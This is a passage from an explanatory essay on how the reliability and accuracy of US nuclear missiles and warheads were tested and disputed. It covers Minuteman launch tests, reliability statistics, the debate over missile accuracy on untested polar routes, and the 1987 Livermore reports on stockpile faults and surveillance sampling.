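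The conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly argued bluntly for the plan in a newspaper column, *Testing Minutemen*. She wrote that taking a missile to Vandenberg and firing it under tightly controlled conditions was not a random operational test. She had tested ammunition in a wartime factory, and she recalled American torpedoes that bounced off Japanese hulls because nobody had tested them properly before the war. She also reported that tests of Poseidon, the Navy's successor to Polaris, had found a 58 percent failure rate, and that the Soviet Union had made more than 100 operational missile tests in ten years.

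The torpedoes are her best example, because they failed from faults that many units shared and that a few realistic firings would have exposed. Poseidon is a weaker example. It shows the value of frequent testing, but not that Minuteman had to be launched from Montana, because the Navy found Poseidon's faults without flying a missile over American towns. The Soviet comparison is little help on the question of launch sites unless one knows how many of those missiles flew from the silos where they stood on alert.

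The main objection to test launches from operational silos is the danger to people under the flight path. In 1966 the Air Force moved five families out of their homes for a flight of a mile or two. A missile launched from Montana would drop its spent first stage on land even if everything worked. If one boost in twenty went wrong, a series of ten launches would have a 40 percent chance of at least one failure, and the destruct system could only affect where the wreckage fell.

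The flights would also have been less realistic than their supporters suggested. Each missile would have carried a destruct system that the missiles on alert did not have, and special equipment of this kind had stopped the launch at Grand Forks on 19 October. The programme could have revealed a fault common to most silos. Ten launches without a failure would have made it unlikely that more than about a quarter of the force had such a fault, but showing that Minuteman was 90 percent reliable would have taken 29 launches without a failure.

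Supporters were right that no other test would combine a real silo with a real flight. Whether the test was worth the risk depended on how much the Air Force could learn about the silo in less risky ways.

### Launches without ignition

SAC had already begun to look for such means. In August 1970 it held the first Modified Operational Missiles test at Grand Forks, in which crews went through every launch procedure except igniting the engine. It ran five of these tests, the last in May 1973, and then replaced them with the Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman programme, or SELM. In the first SELM exercise, in February 1974, eleven Minuteman IIs at Ellsworth responded correctly to launch commands from test control centres and from an aircraft.

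The Air Force still runs these exercises. In one near Winifred, Montana, in September 2025, the launcher door, which weighs more than 100 tons, shot off its silo into a pile of sand, while the missile stayed in place (Malmstrom Air Force Base, 2025).

A simulated launch can find a broken cable, a jammed door, a control unit that does not respond or a crew that makes a mistake, all in the place where the fault would matter. It cannot find a bad igniter, a cracked motor or a guidance unit that fails under acceleration. The two kinds of test complement each other:

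| Part of the launch | Flight from Vandenberg | Simulated launch at a base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch command over the base's own cables | No | Yes |
| Silo door and ground electronics at the base | No | Yes |
| Missile electronics up to ignition | Yes, after reassembly | Yes, with test modifications |
| Ignition and exit from the silo | Yes, from a test silo | No |
| Boost, guidance and re-entry | Yes | No |
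| Nuclear explosion | No | No |

The nuclear explosion is the only step with no test in either column, but the two tests still leave a gap at ignition. A simulated launch stops just before ignition, and a Vandenberg launch ignites the missile in a different silo with different ground equipment. The launch of 28 October 1966 failed at this point. A simulated launch might have caught the fault if it was in the command circuit, but not if it was in the igniter.

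Simulated launches also provide more data, because they do not use up the missile and the Air Force can test many at once. Eleven successes out of eleven support a lower bound of 0.76 on the reliability of the steps they cover, about the same as three years of successful flights at four a year. This bound is somewhat too high, because missiles that take orders from the same control centre are not independent, and a hidden defect in that centre could affect all of them.

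### The flights of 2025 and 2026

On 5 November 2025 the Air Force launched a Wyoming-based Minuteman III from a silo in California in a test called GT 254, for "Glory Trip". The launch order came from a Navy E-6B aircraft, which can take over if an attack destroys the underground launch centres. The flight therefore tested a backup chain of command that most test launches do not use. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* (2025), the military uses this airborne route for a test about once a year.

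GT 255 followed on 3 March 2026 with two test re-entry vehicles. Minuteman III can carry up to three warheads, but each missile on alert had only one as of January 2025. GT 255 was good evidence about a multiple-warhead loading the Air Force might return to, and less direct evidence about the single-warhead loading it had. GT 256 flew on 20 May 2026 in "a highly-controlled testing environment", according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *GT 256*. The launch checked the missile's whole flight but not the silo and cables at its home base, though the command describes it as a complete end-to-end check.

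The Air Force counts more than 300 similar tests. This figure must leave out the earlier models, because the yearly counts in the SAC chronology add up to 391 Minuteman launches from Vandenberg between 1964 and 1979 alone, of which 76 were Minuteman IIIs.

SAC test-launched 44 Minutemen of three models in 1970 but only 11 in 1979, and the Air Force now launches a few a year. In November 2023, controllers destroyed a Minuteman III over the Pacific after a fault in flight.

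### What four launches a year can show

If the Air Force draws four missiles at random from a fleet of 400 in a given year and all four work, the lower bound on reliability at 95 percent confidence is the fourth root of 0.05, or 0.47. Even if 210 of the 400 missiles were duds, four random picks would all work 5 percent of the time.

Evidence accumulates over the years only if old launches still describe the present missiles. The motors, seals and electronics age, and the Air Force has extended the missile's life through several programmes, so a launch in 1985 tested a somewhat different missile from one in 2025. A simple correction is to reduce the weight of each result by a fixed percentage every year. At 10 percent, a success from ten years ago counts for about a third of a new one. The sum of the weights then replaces n in the zero-failure rule.

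| Years without a failure | Launches | Lower bound if old results keep their full value | Lower bound if results lose 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 15 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 75 | 300 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

If results lose 10 percent of their weight each year, four launches a year can never add up to a total weight of more than 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 launches, however long testing continues, so the bound can't rise above 0.93. Together, the 76 Minuteman III flights of the 1970s now count for less than one new launch. If results lose 20 percent a year, the limit is 20 launches and the bound can't rise above 0.86.

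The 10 percent discount is an assumption. The right figure depends on which part is ageing and how fast, and ground inspections of motors and electronics can help to set it. But quoting the full 300 as evidence about today's fleet assumes a discount of zero.

Ageing also makes new faults hard to catch. Suppose a defect spread to another 2 percent of the fleet each year and always made a test flight fail. With four launches a year, the chance of having caught it would pass 50 percent only in the fourth year, when 32 missiles would have it. After seven years, with 56 bad missiles, there would still be a 9 percent chance that no test had shown it. Even when a test fails, engineers must work out whether the defect is spreading or isolated.

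### Keeping the missile until 2050

The Air Force designed Minuteman III for ten years of service. Its successor, Sentinel, is years late, and *ICBM Modernization* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines the consequences of the delay. The Air Force told Congress in 2021 that Minuteman III would reach the end of its life in 2036. Its programme office now judges that operating the missile until 2050 is feasible. Liang (2025), in the *Arms Control Today* article *GAO*, notes that this calls into question earlier statements by Air Force officials that the missile's life could not be extended further.

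Programme officials told GAO that the missile was performing well and that they had enough missiles to keep the required number on alert. They were less sure about ground electrical systems and about small electronic parts such as diodes, resistors and capacitors, which could degrade to unacceptable levels. A flight from Vandenberg does not test the ground equipment at the bases, so evidence about that equipment must come from simulated launches and routine maintenance.

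Each flight test uses up a missile, and GAO found that the limited supply of parts put testing after 2030 at risk, though officials expect to need test flights until 2045. In March 2020 the defense secretary had already allowed the Air Force to fly fewer tests each year to save parts. GAO does not give the numbers. If, for example, the Air Force went from four launches a year to three, the best possible bound under the 10 percent discount would fall from 0.93 to 0.90, and testing from 2026 to 2045 would use 60 missiles instead of 80.

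Testing less now to save parts makes sense if the alternative is no tests later, because a gap in the 2030s would come when the missiles are oldest and old results are least useful. But the Air Force had no plan for test flights after 2030, so it could not know how many parts it needed or how often it could test. GAO recommended that it write one quickly, and the Air Force agreed but did not describe what it would do. In February 2026 GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) repeated the recommendation. By then Sentinel's first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028.

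## The dispute over missile accuracy on routes never flown

The Giant Patriot test flights from Montana, which Congress did not fund, would have gone south-west to the Pacific, while a strike on the Soviet Union would have gone north over the Arctic. Leitenberg (1985) points out in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ever tested a missile over the North Pole. An American test on that route would have crossed Canada, and Soviet radar crews could have mistaken it for an attack. The United States had demonstrated the accuracy of its land-based missiles mainly on flights west from California, and around 1980 critics of a costly new missile began to ask how much those flights proved about accuracy on the northern route.

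### Scatter and offset

Missiles fired at the same target land at different points. The circular error probable (CEP) measures how widely they spread. It is the radius of the circle, centred on the average point of impact, that contains half the shots. Bias is the distance from that average point to the target. A rifle clamped in a vice with a crooked sight has a small CEP and a large bias, because its bullets land close together but far from the target.

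Writers on missiles do not all define CEP the same way. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) centres the CEP circle on the average point of impact. *The Myth of Missile Accuracy* (Andrew and Alexander Cockburn, 1980) centres it on the intended point, so its CEP already includes any bias on the test range. Neither definition includes a bias that would appear only on another route.

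The cost of a bias is easy to calculate if the shots scatter evenly in all directions around their average, following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With no bias, half the shots land within one CEP of the target by definition. If the bias equals the CEP, the share is

½ × (1 − 0.25 × 1.54) ≈ 0.31,

where 0.25 and 1.54 come from adding up the normal distribution over a circle whose centre lies one CEP away from the average shot. The same method gives the other values in this table.

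| Bias | Share of shots within one CEP of the target |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50% |
| Half the CEP | 44% |
| Equal to the CEP | 31% |
| One and a half times the CEP | 16% |
| Twice the CEP | 7% |

Whether a bias is large enough to ruin an attack depends on the target. Bunn and Tsipis estimate that a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American missile silo to destroy it. Against a city, a bias of 300 metres would make almost no difference, because the same warhead does severe damage several kilometres away.

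### How a new route could move the average

Long-range missiles of that period steered by inertial guidance. Onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measured the missile's turns and accelerations, and a computer compared them with the planned path, without any outside signal. The warheads then coasted unguided, so the Cockburns compare the accuracy officials quoted, 600 feet after 6,000 miles, to an artillery shell landing within a yard of a target thirty miles away.

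Accelerometers cannot measure gravity. One inside a freely falling lift would read zero, although the lift is accelerating towards the ground. The guidance computer therefore needs a mathematical model of gravity along the route. The Earth is not a perfect sphere and its density varies, so the model has to be accurate for each route separately. An error in it would make every missile on that route miss in much the same direction.

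At the end of the flight, wind, air density, rain and snow all affect where a warhead lands. It enters the atmosphere at about 7 kilometres per second, and its nose cone burns away unevenly as it falls. The air over Kwajalein, where the American test flights ended, is among the calmest in the world. The Cockburns cite a calculation that a band of jet stream blowing at 180 knots would push a warhead 1,065 feet (325 metres) off target. That figure depends on an assumed drag, and a slimmer warhead would drift less, but a half-megaton warhead had to land closer than that to destroy a silo.

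Errors in the guidance instruments are partly random and partly constant, and engineers can remove much of the constant part, called bias, by testing. Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, told the Cockburns that engineers watched where the test shots fell and adjusted a gyroscope or an accelerometer until the shots landed in the right area. But when they fired a new model on the same range, or the same missile on a slightly different range, the bias changed, and Garwin said nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand.

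An adjustment of this kind can cancel an error on the test range without correcting its cause. Suppose a fault in the gravity model makes missiles on the Pacific range land 200 metres too far, and engineers adjust the instruments to shorten each flight by 200 metres, which brings the bias there to zero. If the gravity error on the northern route instead pushes missiles 100 metres to the left, the adjustment still shortens each flight by 200 metres, and the average impact point is about 224 metres from the target.

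The difference in length between test and wartime routes adds to the problem. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the Soviet Union tested most of its missiles over 6,500 kilometres, although many wartime routes were nearly 10,000 kilometres long. It made a few full-range flights with each type, and engineers had to make the remaining corrections by calculation. The American test route, at about 7,500 kilometres, was also shorter than many wartime routes.

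More tests on the usual range could not have settled the dispute. According to Bunn and Tsipis, an American missile had 25 to 30 initial flight tests. The average impact point of 25 shots scatters only one-fifth as widely as a single shot, so for a missile with a CEP of 250 metres it would probably lie within about 50 metres of the true average. This is precise enough to find any serious bias on the Pacific route to Kwajalein. Another thousand shots would measure that bias more precisely but would not directly measure the bias on a route over the Arctic.

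### The argument over the MX

The dispute mattered because accuracy was central to estimates of how many American silos a Soviet attack could destroy. In late 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a more accurate guidance system. Bunn and Tsipis work through the usual estimate for the SS-19, one of the missiles that carried it, using a CEP of 250 metres and 550-kiloton warheads. One perfectly reliable warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and two independent ones an 86 percent chance. With 2,000 warheads, the Soviet Union could apparently destroy nearly 900 of the 1,000 Minutemen on the ground.

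Officials and commentators called this danger the "window of vulnerability". The Air Force's answer was the MX, a larger missile with ten warheads, which it first proposed to move around so that Soviet planners could not target it. The Congressional Research Service (1981) described the response to missile vulnerability as the most controversial strategic weapons decision before Congress. *The Myth of Missile Accuracy* put the official cost of the MX at $34 billion. People who feared a Soviet strike took the missiles' accuracy as settled. *What is the 'counterforce problem'?*, written from that side of the debate, listed among its "undisputed facts" that flight tests had shown a very high probability of destroying a fixed target, even one under thick concrete.

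The Cockburns disputed this. Besides Garwin, they quoted James Schlesinger, who as Defense Secretary had told senators in secret testimony in 1974, later declassified, that neither side could acquire the accuracy needed for a high-confidence first strike. He said flights from California had given the Air Force a fairly precise figure for accuracy but did not help much in estimating accuracy on the way to the Soviet Union. If accuracy in war turned out at all worse, he said, the American ability to destroy silos "goes to the dogs very quickly".

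The article also overstated its support. It quoted Leslie Gelb, a former Carter official, as calling the acceptance of missile accuracy the administration's greatest defence mistake. In a published exchange of letters (Gelb, Cockburn and Cockburn, 1981), Gelb denied saying this. He had argued that a Soviet first strike depended on a series of very difficult assumptions, and that accuracy was a small part of one of them. The Cockburns replied that they had taken his remark to be mainly about accuracy because that was their subject.

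J. Edward Anderson (1981), an academic at the University of Minnesota, used unclassified figures in *First strike* to examine missile testing and the probabilities of hitting and missing a silo. He found little reason for confidence in the result of a Soviet strike and expected the government to decide by intuition and ideology instead. He also treated an American first-strike capability as acknowledged, which is hard to reconcile with his argument because American missiles would also have flown an untested route.

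Bunn and Tsipis gave the most careful version. They assumed a planner would want to know the worst plausible outcome as well as the average one, and calculated the share of silos that an attack with two warheads per silo would destroy under several conditions. The table converts their bias figures from nautical miles to metres.

| Conditions | No bias | 93 m | 185 m | 278 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
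| Every missile works | 86% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| 75% of missiles work | 72% | 70% | 62% | 50% |
| 75% nominal reliability, warheads interfere with each other, other factors go badly | 45% | 43% | 38% | 31% |

The interference in the last row is "fratricide", in which the dust and winds from one explosion damage or deflect the next warhead. The row describes a run of bad luck for the attacker, not the result Bunn and Tsipis considered likely. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the silos. They also warned that this reassurance was temporary. If the Soviet Union halved the CEP, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos even after some bad luck.

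Bias mattered less in these results than the title of the Cockburns' article might suggest. Reliability of 75 percent lowered the share of silos destroyed from 86 to 72 percent, and adding a bias of 93 metres lowered it only to 70 percent. Bias mattered as much as reliability only when it reached 200 or 300 metres.

Holland and Hoover note that analysts began seriously debating bias only in 1981 and 1982, very late in the argument over the MX. By then the government was close to giving up its plans to hide the missile. Congress eventually agreed to put 50 MXs in ordinary Minuteman silos, although the vulnerability of those silos had been the main reason for building a new missile.

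### The reply from inside the programme

Colonel Alan MacLaren, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for strategic missiles, told the Cockburns that gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". The work on gravity relied on satellites. Many pass over the Arctic, and gravity bends their orbits, so scientists can map the gravity field along routes that no missile has flown by tracking them.

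The physics favours the engineers on this point. A typical intercontinental flight is about 10,000 kilometres long and rises to about 1,500 kilometres, according to *Chasing Gravity's Rainbow*, a study of American missile testing (Wilkes, van Frank and Hayes, 1991). Small local irregularities in gravity weaken quickly with height, so they matter most near the launch site, which the missile's owner can survey on the ground. Even the Cockburns accepted that satellites gave reasonably precise information about gravity over the Pole, but they argued that some irregularities must remain because scientists still could not predict the satellites' own positions exactly.

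The answer depends on the size of the remaining error. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that gravity errors contribute several tens of metres, and by their figures a bias below about 100 metres hardly affects an attack on silos. They also thought that peacetime testing should remove the largest biases in the guidance system. The engineers therefore had the stronger case on gravity. Weather is harder to dismiss, because planners cannot use satellite gravity maps to predict the wind over North Dakota on the day of an attack, and the same wind would move every warhead falling there.

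A calculated limit also covers only the errors that someone has thought of. Leitenberg's list of possible causes of bias ends with anything that nobody has considered. The critics' best evidence was Garwin's statement that the bias had shifted on every new range without anyone predicting it, because it described failures of the same models that engineers would have to trust over the Arctic.

Engineers could have tested those models without going near the Pole. Wilkes and colleagues report that the open ocean at the end of the Pacific range allowed many flight lengths and directions. The Air Force could have recorded a predicted bias for an unfamiliar Pacific route and then flown it. Several correct predictions would have been good evidence that the models were accurate for the northern route, and several wrong ones would have supported Garwin. Any such results would have been secret, as nearly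 all accuracy data were, so outsiders had to choose between Garwin's word and MacLaren's.

American analysts knew even less about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Leitenberg notes that they could not measure it directly, because they could see where test warheads landed but not where the crews had aimed. In March 1985 an American intelligence estimate lowered the SS-19's assessed accuracy by more than a third. This reduced the estimated chance that two of its warheads would destroy a Minuteman silo from 0.76 to 0.54. In an attack on 1,000 silos, with every warhead working, the expected number of surviving silos rose from 240 to 460. Revising the estimate of the missile's ordinary scatter changed the forecast as much as a bias of nearly 300 metres did in Bunn and Tsipis's table.

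### Who decides that a test resembles war

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the dispute in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance based on archives and interviews with engineers, officers and former defence secretaries. He argued that an accuracy figure depends not only on measurement but also on instruments, models and agreement among experts about what the tests represent. He did not claim that missiles were inaccurate or that accuracy was a fiction.

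A test flight to Kwajalein counts as evidence about a wartime flight to Siberia only if people accept that the differences between the two do not matter. More flights to Kwajalein cannot show this, and a flight to Siberia would have meant war. The experts therefore rely on theory and on their trust in those who did the work. A critic who thinks the differences matter can accept every measured impact and still reject the conclusion about wartime accuracy.

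Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, applies MacKenzie's point to American interceptors, which try to hit an incoming warhead in space. In the tests, the target carried a satellite-navigation transmitter or a radar beacon, and the interceptor had to distinguish it from decoys that looked very different. Supporters treated a hit as proof that the idea worked, while critics thought the tests left out the difficulty. The critics could point out that an enemy's warhead would not carry a beacon. This was a more specific complaint than that of people who doubted missile accuracy over the Arctic, who could only say that unknown errors might appear.

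MacKenzie also asked why some people doubted the missiles more than others. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that doubt about a technology first falls and then rises with distance from it, rather than rising steadily. The trough is the point where doubt is lowest. In this scheme, the engineers who produce the figures have moderate doubts, because they know how much judgement goes into them. People who use the figures and are committed to the programme, but do not produce the evidence themselves, doubt least. People who are alienated from the programme or committed to a rival doubt most.

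Several people in the missile dispute fit this pattern. MacLaren, from the programme's management, was confident. LeMay and Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, doubted missiles and favoured bombers. Later critics used similar doubts to oppose the MX. Schlesinger is an exception, because as defense secretary he was the chief user of the accuracy figures, yet he gave the senators one of the bluntest warnings about them.

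A blog post on MacKenzie's work, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the graph's horizontal axis mixes distance from the work with political position. Goldwater doubted missiles because he wanted bombers, and his distance from the guidance laboratory may have had little to do with it. The objection is fair, since the graph is a sketch and does not plot measured data. The trough is still a useful warning about whose confidence to discount, but it does not show who is right, because an alienated critic may have found a real fault and a committed manager may have good data.

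### Does uncertainty prevent a first strike?

Many critics found the missing evidence reassuring. Leitenberg stresses that the uncertainty applied to both sides, so it weakened an American attack on Soviet silos but also meant that more American missiles would survive a Soviet attack. He quotes the analyst Sienkiewicz, who wrote that the "dominant uncertainties now reside with the aggressor". An attacker must destroy almost all of the victim's weapons, because even a fraction of them could do terrible damage in return.

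A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 silos and has a 0.9 chance against each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. Now suppose that a country retaliates with 100 warheads that each have only a 0.5 chance of working. It can expect about 50 to work, and the chance that fewer than 35 do is below 1 in 1,000.

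An attacker might accept some surviving silos, and with a 0.9 chance of destroying each one would expect only ten of the 100 to survive. It could also send more warheads. Two independent warheads per silo raise the chance of destroying each silo from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance of destroying all 100 to 0.37. Three warheads raise the chance of destroying all 100 to 0.90. Fratricide limits the benefit of extra warheads, and Bunn and Tsipis found that in their unfavourable case a third warhead per silo would raise the share of silos destroyed only from 45 to 57 percent. Even so, an attacker with enough warheads can reduce the effect of independent failures.

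Adding warheads helps much less against bias, because the second warhead would tend to miss in the same direction as the first. Bunn and Tsipis compare an attack to rolling dice. If errors are independent, an attack with 2,000 warheads is like 2,000 rolls, whose average hardly varies, but if all the warheads share an error, the attack is like a single roll. Errors from gravity and weather would probably affect whole groups of missiles or targets, so an attack on six missile fields might be something like six rolls.

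Shared errors also change the figure of 3 in 100,000, which assumes that the attack on each silo succeeds or fails independently. If the whole 0.1 chance of failure comes from one error common to all the warheads, the attacker destroys all 100 silos nine times in ten and none of them one time in ten. Both outcomes are far more likely than if the failures were independent. The case for deterrence then rests on whether a leader would accept a 10 percent risk of starting a nuclear war with the enemy's silos intact. Bunn and Tsipis thought that nobody would take such a gamble without extremely high confidence. Their view is plausible, but it is a judgement about leaders in a crisis, which the arithmetic cannot settle.

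A common-cause fault does more to weaken the argument about retaliation. If the 0.5 chance of working describes a single fault that disables either all 100 warheads or none, the country is equally likely to deliver all of them or none, instead of delivering about half. The chance that fewer than 35 warheads work rises from below 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

A bias of 300 metres could spoil an attack on silos but would scarcely protect a city from retaliation, so uncertainty about accuracy weighs more on the attacker. Uncertainty about whether missiles will launch or warheads will explode affects a first strike and retaliation alike. The corroded arming device in the Polaris warhead would have protected a Soviet city as well as a Soviet silo. In January 1967, according to a former Air Force official whose memoir the Cockburns quote, guidance system failures had put 40 percent of the new Minuteman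 IIs out of action. Maintenance crews could see those failures, but a hidden fault on the same scale would have reduced retaliation without warning.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a fault that nobody has discovered does not encourage an attack. Even an attacker who suspected the fault would face a one-in-two chance of full retaliation. The danger is greatest if the attacker learns for certain of a fault that the defender has not discovered.

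Having different kinds of delivery systems gives some protection against a fault that disables one kind. Bunn and Tsipis put land-based missiles at only a quarter of American strategic forces, with the rest on submarines and bombers. If each of the three forces had a 10 percent chance of a fault that disabled all of it, and the faults were unrelated, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a thousand. The chance is higher if the forces use similar warhead parts or if the same laboratories make the same mistake in judging them.

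## The 1987 dispute over whether stockpile faults need nuclear tests

An undiscovered fault could disable a whole type of warhead, as corrosion threatened to do to the W47, so a government needs to know which kinds of test would find it. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens 1987), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes a bill before Congress in 1987 to stop paying for nuclear explosive tests above one kiloton, when the limit was 150 kilotons. On 30 March Representative Les Aspin, four other congressmen and Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore. They asked whether past warhead faults showed that the country needed nuclear explosions to find or correct such faults, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding would be enough.

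The legislators wanted Ray Kidder, a senior Livermore physicist, to answer the question. Batzel agreed but also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate answer. In October 1987 Livermore produced two reports on the same history, with conflicting conclusions.

Miller and colleagues argued that the United States needed nuclear tests. They thought inspection and rebuilding could replace tests only until the experts' judgement faded, perhaps in three to five years. Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, found that the existing warheads deserved high confidence and that the country could rebuild them reliably without nuclear tests.

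### Fifteen designs or fourteen

Since 1958 the United States had put 41 warhead designs into service, 16 from Livermore and 25 from Los Alamos, the other weapons design laboratory. Miller and colleagues list 15 that needed nuclear tests after deployment, with 24 separate problems among them. In about three-quarters of these designs, a nuclear test revealed the problem. They stress that experts had thought each weapon adequately tested when it entered service.

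They also write that engineers fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, though they don't say how many. In the W58, a warhead for a later Polaris missile, internal parts were corroding and might have reduced the yield. The designers corrected this using computer calculations and what they had learned from a nuclear test of another weapon with a similar problem. Kidder could cite this as a repair made without a nuclear test, and Miller could reply that it depended on an earlier test.

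Kidder reviewed 14 designs, nine from the 1960s, which he called the "Sixties Nine", and five from the 1980s. The fullest public account of his cases is Mello's *No Serious Problems* (1995), a review for Tri-Valley CAREs, a Californian group critical of Livermore's weapons work. Miller's list also contains nine early designs, so the two counts seem to differ by one later warhead, possibly the one that Miller and colleagues could not name for reasons of secrecy.

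Some of the listed problems were not failures to explode properly. Seven of the 24 concerned one-point safety, which matters in an accident and not in war, although the W47's safety device also stopped warheads from working. The W79 artillery shell entered service with a simpler design than the Army had wanted because a part was too hard to make. Designers knew about this shortcoming from the start, and a later test certified the fuller version.

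Kidder found that only one design, the W68 warhead for the Poseidon missile, had developed reliability problems after more than four years in service. The popular account puts the W47's worst year at 1966, six years after production began. Both claims can be true, because a fault can appear early and spread later.

### What the moratorium did

Both sides traced many of the early faults to the moratorium of 1958–61, when the United States stopped nuclear testing but deployed seven new warhead designs. When testing resumed, the laboratories found that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further nuclear tests could resolve. Five of the ten new designs deployed by 1964 developed such problems too.

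The W52, the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, shows how this could happen. In 1959 two accidents with its conventional explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a safer explosive and, because a moratorium prevented it from testing the new version, relied on calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident that they did not test the warhead at once when the moratorium ended. It entered service in April 1962. When they exploded one, it gave only a fraction of the expected yield, too little to be of military use. Within three months they had redesigned the warhead and tested it successfully.

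The W45, which armed several short-range weapons, was also partly a product of the moratorium. Its designers believed they had tested it well, but when they exploded an aged one, it gave half the expected yield. Livermore needed five tests to determine how the various versions would perform and how often crews should service them. The explosive also slowly changed shape, which led to a modified design and another test.

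The ageing problem also affected six Los Alamos designs, making it a common-cause fault in warheads from both laboratories. Miller and colleagues consider a repeat much less likely, but note that modern warheads also share explosives, detonators and security features.

The moratorium was the closest thing either side had to an experiment on a test ban, but the laboratories were also hurrying new designs into service at the time. Miller saw it as a preview of any future ban because the laboratories could not test and lost experienced staff. Kidder blamed the faults on the haste, and he noted that by 1987 designers had another quarter-century of tests and far better computers. He thought a ban would do much less harm if the country deployed no new designs during it.

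The W52 case supports Kidder's argument, since the fault came from a change that nobody had tested. The W45 case is less clear because the designers did not know they had left anything out. Later weapons had a somewhat better record. Three of the eleven new designs that entered the stockpile between 1970 and 1987 needed further nuclear tests, compared with five of the ten deployed by 1964. But if the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least this favourable to the later weapons about a quarter of the time.

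### How much testing is enough

Kidder argued that the faults arose mainly because the laboratories had tested the weapons too little before deploying them. He had made the same argument about the W45, W47 and W52 in an earlier paper, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*. In Mello's summary, the five later cases followed the same pattern. Two production warheads differed from the prototypes the laboratories had exploded, and one of them failed to perform as expected. Two others had never had a nuclear test after exposure to the heat, cold and handling they would meet on the way to a target; one worked and one did not. In the fifth case the laboratory had to replace an explosive it had never tested adequately.

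Miller and colleagues replied that a "thoroughly tested" warhead does not exist. Each design had only a few nuclear tests, which could not cover every temperature, age and enemy defence. Designers had to choose the tests that seemed most important, and they could choose wrongly.

Kidder's explanation has a hindsight problem. Any fault that a late test uncovers is one that earlier tests missed, so it is always possible to say afterwards that the testing was inadequate. The explanation is informative only if someone can set a standard for adequate testing before the fault appears. Kidder's cases do suggest one, which is to explode a warhead from the production line, include the temperature extremes, and explode another if anyone changes an important part. The W52 clearly failed this standard. Whether every warhead in service in 1987 met it was a factual question, and Kidder had proposed identifying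 and fixing any that did not.

The W80, the warhead for the air-launched cruise missile, is the hardest case for both sides. Los Alamos put it through extensive non-nuclear tests, some at the lowest temperature it had to withstand, and saw no sign of trouble. A nuclear test at that temperature then gave a small fraction of the expected yield. A modified version passed a second cold test. Miller and colleagues add that nobody could yet reproduce the failure on a computer from basic physics. Non-nuclear evidence had plainly misled the designers, as Miller argued. But the nuclear test that revealed the fault came before deployment, as Kidder's standard required.

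Kidder also compared the yields that designers had predicted with the yields they measured. They agreed "remarkably" well, and he reasoned that warheads must tolerate small variations in manufacture, or the predictions would have failed more often. Miller and colleagues answered that designers built generous safety margins into first tests and only later trimmed them to save weight or add features. Kidder's evidence is therefore strong for ordinary conditions and weaker for the extremes, where the W80 failed. Miller's objection applies mainly to designs still under development, because a country that only preserved its old warheads would have no reason to trim their margins.

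### From a sampled warhead to a repair

Congress's second question was about inspection. Stockpile surveillance, the practice of regularly withdrawing weapons from service to inspect and test their parts, began in 1958. For decades staff drew about 11 warheads of each type at random every year. Sandia Lab News, the staff newspaper of Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as the core of the programme for the nine types then in service. That comes to about 99 warheads a year, which agrees with the Department of Energy Inspector General's figure of just under 100.

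Technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas take the warheads apart and inspect them. According to the National Academies, they extensively test whether the non-nuclear parts of about 70 percent of the sample work. They convert the other 30 percent into unarmed units for flight tests. Each year they also cut open the nuclear components of one warhead of each type to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes.

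When something looks wrong, engineers confirm it and find the cause, then work out how many other warheads might have the same fault and how it would affect them. GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996) distinguishes a defect, which is any observable anomaly, from a failure, which would stop the weapon from working as intended. The remedy may be to replace a part across the stockpile, change a production process, or lower the reliability figure that the Energy Department gives the military, though some findings need no physical change.

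Routine surveillance found, without a nuclear test, that the W68 warhead's explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore judged that the whole stock would eventually stop working, so it rebuilt every warhead with a more stable explosive. It then exploded one in a nuclear test under simulated extreme conditions. The yield was lower than predicted, though still acceptable, and the laboratory told the Navy to keep strictly to certain maintenance procedures.

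### What 22 warheads can show

Sampling 11 warheads a year gives 22 in two years. According to the National Academies, the programme's goal is a 90 percent chance of detecting, within two years, a flaw that affects 10 percent or more of the warheads of a type. Engineers call this the "90-10-2" rule.

Suppose a share f of the stock has the fault and inspectors draw n warheads at random. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − f, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching it is

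1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 0.10 and n = 22, the chance that every draw misses the fault is 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the chance of catching it is about 90 percent. For f = 0.02, the chance of missing it is 0.98²², or about 0.64, so the chance of catching it falls to about 36 percent. The calculation is the zero-failure rule worked in reverse.

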